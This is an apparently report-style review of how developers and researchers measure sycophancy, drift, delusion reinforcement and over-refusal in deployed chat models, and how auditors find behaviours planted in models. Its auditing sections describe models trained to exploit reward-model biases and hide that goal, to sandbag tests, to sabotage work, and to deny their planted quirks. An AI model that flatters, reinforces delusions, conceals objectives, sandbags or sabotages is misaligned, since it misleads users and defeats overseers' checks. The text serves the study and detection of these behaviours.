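A user trial can reveal sycophancy if the developer grades the answers as well as counting ratings. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In a random sample of answers from early trials, sycophancy was less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. On a fixed set of messages, the average sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052.

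The two results agree well, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. A model can learn to score well with a grader while staying sycophantic in ways the grader doesn't detect. Live traffic provides conversations that nobody selected for the test, but it wouldn't correct for this problem if the same grader scored both.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) reports that many users complained about losing GPT-4o's manner, and that OpenAI brought the older model back for paying customers. User approval had been misleading in April, and by August some users wanted a more sycophantic model back, so developers can't use approval to measure whether a persona is safe.

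### What OpenAI and Anthropic now report

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, hallucination, deception or reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to offer some models to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

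OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, now cover more of the behaviour that persona training can change. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is more helpful on legitimate ones. Astra was also less likely to add needless or judgmental caveats. To test factual accuracy, OpenAI reran conversations in which users had flagged an error and checked Astra's responses for that error and any others. Astra made substantially fewer errors.

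OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance by simulating long conversations in which the user's messages respond to the model's answers, and it grades every answer instead of only the last. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored lower on this test than its predecessor, but not significantly. An online trial showed no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI said it would investigate why the two results differed.

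The same card corrects some health scores for answer length, because longer answers tend to score higher. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the gain over GPT-5.3 Instant was 3.0 points before the correction and 1.8 after it, so longer answers seem to explain about 40% of the apparent gain. A similar correction would be useful when testing any persona that makes a model wordier.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports both kinds of refusal error for single requests, with and without the system prompt used in the claude.ai app.

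| Error | Setting | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response facilitated harm | No system prompt | 2.29% | 3.35% |
| Response facilitated harm | claude.ai | 1.71% | 0.80% |
| Refused a harmless request | No system prompt | 0.40% | 0.59% |
| Refused a harmless request | claude.ai | 0.99% | 1.54% |

Without the system prompt, the new model gave more harmful responses and more needless refusals, so it hadn't simply become more or less cautious. In the app, harmful responses fell by about half, while needless refusals rose by about half. Anthropic similarly changed the system prompt to address most of a decline in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm.

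Anthropic also had another model conduct about 2,900 test sessions with Sonnet 5, which a judge scored on several dozen traits. Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. People who tried the model before release also reported less sycophancy and a cooler tone in personal conversations. The two sources agree, and they show a side effect of reducing sycophancy that a sycophancy score alone would miss.

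Some pilot users complained that the model hedged too much on factual questions. A calibration test would help check this by measuring how often the hedged answers were wrong. The card has sections on factual hallucinations and the honesty benchmark MASK, but none on calibration.

### Small declines and moving baselines

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a decline that builds up over several releases. On difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy fell with each new Instant model, from 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 90.8%, 84.5% and 81.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI treats the last drop as statistically insignificant, which may be right. But the total fall is 11.4 points, and comparing GPT-5.5 Instant directly with GPT-5.1 Instant would test whether that is significant. Comparisons between consecutive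 models could also miss a persona that became slightly warmer and less accurate with each update.

Some of the test sets also seem too small to detect moderate changes. In the hate category, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 7.7 points lower than its predecessor, but the difference wasn't significant in McNemar's test. If the two models' results had differed on 15% of the prompts, about 100 prompts would have been enough to make that drop significant.

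These tests deliberately use hard cases, so their error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated how often disallowed content would appear in traffic resembling real conversations. A developer needs both kinds of test, because hard cases make a change easier to detect and ordinary conversations show how many users it would affect.

Readers can't easily combine figures from different system cards to see a longer trend. OpenAI says its comparison scores come from the latest versions of earlier models, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch. Anthropic's scores for older models also change between cards because it updates the tests. To track a persona over several years, a developer would have to keep old checkpoints and run the same test on all of them.

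### Testing a model that changes under the same name

Outsiders have tried to track such changes. In an early example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with their June successors and found large differences on several tasks. Kaplan notes that they also checked how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Without a check like this, researchers can mistake random variation between runs for the effect of an update.

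Kirgis and colleagues report a much larger change in conversations with a vulnerable user. They used prompts from SpiralBench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a trusting user who may drift into delusions or conspiracy theories. In one opening message, the user says they slept two hours and saw lifts stop at the floor they were thinking of. Each conversation lasts 20 turns. Graders mark good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and rate each instance's strength from 1 to 3.

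SpiralBench's original run tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface (API) in mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of its prompts in early October under the same model name. On those prompts, bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one in August, but by October there was more good behaviour than bad.

The October reversal looks less extreme in the human graders' scores, where good behaviour led by 2.6 to 1. Only GPT-5 graded the August conversations, so the comparison over time depends on a single judge model. But GPT-4o's API scores stayed roughly the same between the two runs, so a general change in the simulated user or the grading is unlikely to explain the reversal.

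OpenAI had updated the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant with one released on 3 October, which OpenAI had trained to recognise distress and respond with care. The share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on those involving emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API name Kirgis and colleagues used points to whatever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses. If they ran their tests after 3 October, this update probably explains much of the reversal, although this link appears in neither source.

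OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This choice lowered the August scores and probably made the improvement look larger than it would in ordinary use. The addendum also doesn't report over-refusal, so readers can't tell whether the update made the model too cautious with users who weren't in distress.

On SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. With that many questions, the increase in wrong answers is probably not just noise, but OpenAI gives no significance test. The increase is in the direction expected from the warmth experiments, but many other changes to the model could have caused it.

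### The app and the API behave differently

To see what ChatGPT users would experience, Kirgis and colleagues also ran the conversations in the app. Research assistants pasted in the simulated user's messages by hand because the app offers no practical way to automate this. The table shows the human graders' average scores per turn, weighted by strength.

| Model | Setting | Bad behaviour | Good behaviour |
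|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | App | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5 | App | 2.26 | 3.22 |

The API test made GPT-4o look worse than it did in the app, and GPT-5 slightly better. In the app, GPT-4o scored 0.81 per turn for suggestions to seek help, compared with 0.02 through the API. OpenAI describes the API versions as matching those in ChatGPT, but the app may use a different system prompt, safety filters or a router that sends sensitive conversations to another model.

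In the app, the two models encouraged delusions to a similar degree in the first few turns but diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. A test of only the first few answers could therefore have made GPT-4o look safer than GPT-5.

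These results come from only 14 conversations in each setting, and the graders often disagreed. Two people's scores for the same turn had a correlation of 0.21 for sycophancy and 0.68 for suggestions to seek help. The simulated user may also behave differently from a real one. *DelusionEval* (2026) avoids that problem by using excerpts from real people's conversations. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour 18.4 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, but discouraged self-harm more often (30.0% compared with 16.6%).

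### Finding the cause of a change

Observing a deployed model can show that its behaviour changed, and sometimes that users suffered, but usually not why. Kirgis and colleagues argue that GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o shows the influence of company policy, because the improvement followed a public backlash. OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic supports this argument. But GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from that training.

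OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause the April failure, but it published no experiment that separated them. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model. Removing one change at a time would take fewer versions but could miss some interactions. Only OpenAI has the checkpoints, reward signals and data to run these tests. It was also the only one able to trace the goblin metaphors to a reward for its "Nerdy" personality.

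Outsiders could still make comparisons over time more reliable by rerunning the same conversations every month with the same simulated user and judge, and including an open model whose weights they have stored. If the stored model's scores also moved, the test itself would have changed. Developers could help by giving each version a dated name and keeping it available, so that outsiders could test the old and new versions on the same day.

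## Trials with planted changes, and what each method costs

Users' complaints showed OpenAI what its review of GPT-4o had missed. A side effect that users don't notice leaves no such trace, so nobody knows what share of real side effects any method catches. To get a miss rate, researchers have to train a model to behave in a particular way and see whether an auditor who doesn't know what they planted can find it:

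$$\text{miss rate}=1-\frac{\text{planted changes found}}{\text{changes planted}}$$

Such trials also need some harmless models, because an auditor who raises an alarm about every model never misses anything.

### The search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to keep this objective secret. Four teams of researchers then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Diff Mining* reports that the exercise involved 52 biases and that tens of researcher-hours weren't enough for every team.

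Three successes in four attempts give a miss rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 81%. The same people can't repeat the trial to narrow this interval because they now know the answer.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an automated agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the same objective in 13% of its attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on an early guess, but each new agent starts afresh, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The key tools were searching the training data by meaning and reading the model's internals. A persona developer can search the training data too, but may find nothing if the data contains no examples of the side effect.

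Another of Anthropic's agents wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had described to it. In 88% of its runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and the failures were mostly on subtle or rare behaviours. An agent that had to look for problems without a description found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the many transcripts it produced. The results from the hidden-objective game may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had also used that game to develop the agent.

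### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Several of these behaviours resemble side effects a persona developer might worry about, such as flattering users, deferring to them when they're wrong, encouraging emotional attachment and inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on sample conversations and others on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained every model not to admit to its planted behaviour, using either a milder or a stricter method.

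Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation, it could write 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. The table shows the share of investigations in which at least one guess was correct.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Chat and sampling of user messages, in bulk | 53.2% |
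| Chat and prefilled answers, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue a text outside the chat format. User sampling has the model write the user's message, and prefilling sets the first words of its answer. To prompt the model in bulk, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, text completion, user sampling and prefilling did no better than chat alone. The auditor never used text completion in two thirds of the investigations where it was available.

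The averages overstate what a persona developer can expect from the bulk tools. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but developers usually instil a persona by training on conversations, where the gains were modest. When models trained on conversations were also strictly trained not to confess, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Tools that read or modify activations helped mainly with document-trained models given the milder secrecy training, raising the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into word predictions, helped little overall. Steering towards honesty did harm because it produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on them.

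Results also varied by behaviour. Ordinary chat reliably exposed flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion. Deference to mistaken users was much harder to detect, with 17 successes in 64 investigations. With Petri's transcripts, the auditor succeeded in 41. But the transcripts lowered the successes for a planted concern with animal welfare from 60 to 37, apparently because the auditor relied on them and explored less. When a model grew steadily more enthusiastic, the transcripts described the change directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy.

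AuditBench can't be used to measure a false alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted change and the auditor isn't penalized for making nine wrong guesses. Haiku 4.5 is also far from the strongest model now available, so a stronger auditor might do better.

### Newer tools

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nearly 600 versions of one Llama model to have known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes such a model report what it has learned. With this adapter, the AuditBench auditor succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for bulk text completion, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point.

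On a reconstruction of the model with the hidden objective, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 biases, a miss rate of 69%. Without the adapter, the model's answers revealed two. The underlying objective never appeared in its answers, with or without the adapter. *Diff Mining* detected a similar share of these biases, but the related words it finds are weaker evidence than a description of the bias.

The adapter also reports behaviors that models don't have. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. It reported sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about them and in 15.8% of its answers about models that didn't sandbag. A developer would need to run it on the starting checkpoint and a control model before believing any report.

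Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measure how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They train it on blatant examples but let only a small random share $p$ of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less training to show it openly. If $e_p$ is the judge's score for the behaviour after this restricted training, the measure is

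$$R_p=\frac{e_p}{e_{100\%}}$$

Ten kinds of attack prompt failed to distinguish five models with planted changes from their controls, but training 5% of the weights distinguished all five. This method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an unmodified model, although Kane and colleagues had selected models that clearly showed their planted behaviour.

Their most relevant result for persona work concerns an unplanted behaviour. Qwen3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run any. With 5% of the weights trained, $R_p$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found neither of the last two in the model.

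A persona developer could train both checkpoints on blatant flattery and see which one learns it sooner. However, the developer has to suspect flattery first, and a warm model might learn it faster only because the examples sound warm. The method also takes many short training runs, 70 for each behaviour in the AuditBench comparison (seven values of $p$, five repetitions and two models). Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

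### Harmless models that look suspicious

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* shows that harmless oddities can mislead an audit. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations had one team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three performed normally but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and activation probes. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

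With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two of five right, still slightly worse than chance. Training on one correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

A persona is this kind of distracting habit. A tester who finds a warm or sarcastic model strange may then find evidence against it, as the judges of the sarcastic persona did when they mistook irony for misalignment.

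An easier trial went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. The five models' scores on capability benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, didn't differ significantly. Anthropic's version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher then had two hours to judge the models and got all five right.

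The automated summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Transcripts from the other two contained clear sabotage, and Petri had usually scored those transcripts correctly, but their scores barely changed an average taken over thousands of conversations. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This takes little work and would also suit persona testing, since a serious side effect may appear in only a few conversations.

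### How closely planted quirks resemble side effects

Planted quirks are probably easier to find than a persona's side effects in most respects. The training data contains thousands of consistent examples of a planted quirk, but it may contain none of a side effect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of the model, and that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder to detect. Planted quirks also tend to be strong, and a model that always flatters is much easier to recognise than one whose error rate has risen by seven points.

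AuditBench is harder in one respect, because its models have learned to deny their behaviour, which persona fine-tuning does not particularly encourage. The closest match to persona-tuned models is therefore the AuditBench models that learned from conversations and had milder secrecy training. On those, the activation tools scored within about a point of ordinary chat.

The largest difference from a persona developer's situation is that these trials planted a quirk in an otherwise ordinary model. None seems to have hidden one beneath a deliberate change of manner. A trial could do this by training several warm models on the same conversations and adding a known share of answers that accept a user's false belief, from zero in one model to, say, 10% in another. This would measure how strong a side effect has to be before each method can detect it. The warm model with no added answers would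 show how often a method wrongly flags warmth as harm, though any side effects of the warmth itself would have to be measured separately.

### The price of checking one checkpoint

The prices below are for comparing one new 32-billion-parameter checkpoint with its predecessor. They assume $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens, $3 per GPU-hour and $50 per hour of staff time. These rates are round figures for comparison, not quoted prices, and a developer should replace them with current ones.

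The warmth experiments used 1,625 questions in nine contexts, with and without a false belief:

$$1{,}625\times 9\times 2=29{,}250\text{ replies per checkpoint}$$

The two checkpoints would write about 11.8 million tokens, assuming four characters per token and the average reply lengths that Ibrahim and colleagues report. If each question has 100 tokens, and the judge model reads 600 tokens and writes 20 per grade, the computing would cost about $210 in total. If two people each check 235 grades at a minute per grade, they would need about eight hours combined, which would cost about $400, nearly twice as much as the computing. An exact repeat of the published analysis would cost more because it has about 50% more graded answers per model.

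The open-ended comparison by Kempf and colleagues needs 1,500 replies per checkpoint and 1,000 calls to list differences. The judge checks up to ten hypotheses per call on all 1,500 pairs, so forty hypotheses would take 6,000 judge calls, or 60,000 if it checked them one by one. With 500-token replies and about 2,000 tokens of reading per judge call, this costs about $50. A person spending 15 minutes on each hypothesis would need ten hours.

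In logit comparison, each checkpoint processes 30,000 tokens of existing text without generating any. The calculation takes seconds on a modern GPU, so an hour on two GPUs is a generous allowance, mostly for loading the models.

| Method | Replies | Other model calls | Computing | Staff hours | Total | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual test in 18 conditions | 58,500 | 58,500 | $210 | 8 | $610 | Chat |
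| Open-ended comparison | 3,000 | 7,000 | $50 | 10 | $550 | Chat |
| AuditBench-style agent, 16 runs per checkpoint | 1,600 | 1,600 | $90 | 4 | $290 | Chat; more for bulk tools |
| Petri-style conversations, 2,100 per checkpoint | 42,000 | 46,200 | $790 | 2 | $890 | Chat |
| Logit comparison | 0 | 0 | $6 | 1 | $56 | Both models' logits and a shared tokenizer |
| Trait readings from activations | 0 | 0 | $6 | 1 | $56 | Both models' weights |
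| Human audit, as in the sandbagging game | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | 48 | At least $2,400 | Weights |

The agent row assumes 50 steps per run, with an average of 25,000 tokens reread at each step. The conversation row assumes ten turns of 500 tokens, with each model rereading about 3,000 tokens per turn. Storing repeated text would lower both costs. The human audit figure is the sandbagging game's 240 hours divided by its five models. The staff hours for the agent and for the logit and activation methods are guesses.

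The low totals for logits and activations don't include the behavioural test that a developer still needs to find out whether users would get worse answers. Training the Delta-Crosscoder, also an internal method, took thousands of times as much text as a logit comparison needs.

An outside tester can often use only the methods that work through chat, because few companies release the weights of both checkpoints. The old checkpoint may also become unavailable, and then the tester can't compare the two even through chat.

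A smaller factual test would save most of the computing. It would ask each question twice, once plainly and once as a sad user with a false belief. This would take 6,500 replies for both checkpoints and cost less than $25. It would cover the combination that did the most damage in Qwen 32B, but it would miss effects that appear only with angry or admiring users. Measuring calibration by sampling each plain question ten times would take 32,500 replies.

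Training a control model would cost less than the roughly $105 needed to run the full factual test on it. Two passes over 1,617 conversations of at most 1,024 tokens come to about 3.3 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model takes about $6\times10^{17}$ operations, or roughly half an hour on a GPU that performs 400 trillion a second. Training would still cost less than the test if it took several times as long.

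### False alarms and the cost of building a test

Checking false alarms can cost more than running the tests. The table allows ten staff hours for checking a list of 40 hypotheses. If 40 to 95% of them were false, as in the searches without safeguards that Madras and colleagues studied, checking the false ones would take 4 to 9.5 of those hours.

Errors about whole checkpoints are more expensive. Suppose 20 of 100 persona checkpoints have a serious side effect, and a method flags 60% of these and 20% of the harmless ones. It raises 12 correct alarms and 16 false ones, and misses eight bad checkpoints. If each alarm takes a day of staff time to investigate, the false ones take 128 hours and cost $6,400. That is more than the computing cost of a logit comparison on all 100 checkpoints, even without counting the cost of delaying 16 good releases. The eight misses may matter far more, but the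 harm from them falls largely on users.

Somebody also has to build each test. If building costs $B$, running it costs $c$ and the developer uses it on $n$ checkpoints, the cost per checkpoint is

$$\frac{B}{n}+c$$

A week of work to build a new factual test costs $2,000 at the assumed rate. Including that work, the test costs $2,610 if used on one checkpoint, or $710 per checkpoint if used on 20. The open-ended comparison costs almost nothing to build because it starts from ordinary prompts, so it has an advantage for a developer who trains a single persona.

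Some internal methods are cheap to run because most of their cost is in the setup. Labelling 156 checkpoints to calibrate the seven-trait monitor for one model would cost about $16,000 with the full factual test, or about $900 with the plain questions alone. Fine-tuning 600 models for the introspection adapter, at two GPU-hours each, would cost $3,600 before training the adapter itself. Shenoy and colleagues describe the upfront cost as high, though the adapter is then cheap to apply to many models with the same starting checkpoint.

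Planting changes to test a developer's own procedure is fairly cheap by comparison. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones. If each conversation has 1,000 newly written tokens, the writing costs $60 per behaviour, so ten planted side effects would cost about $600, plus the cost of reading, filtering and training. Ten is a small sample, so even if the procedure found every one, its true miss rate on side effects of that kind could be as high as 26%.
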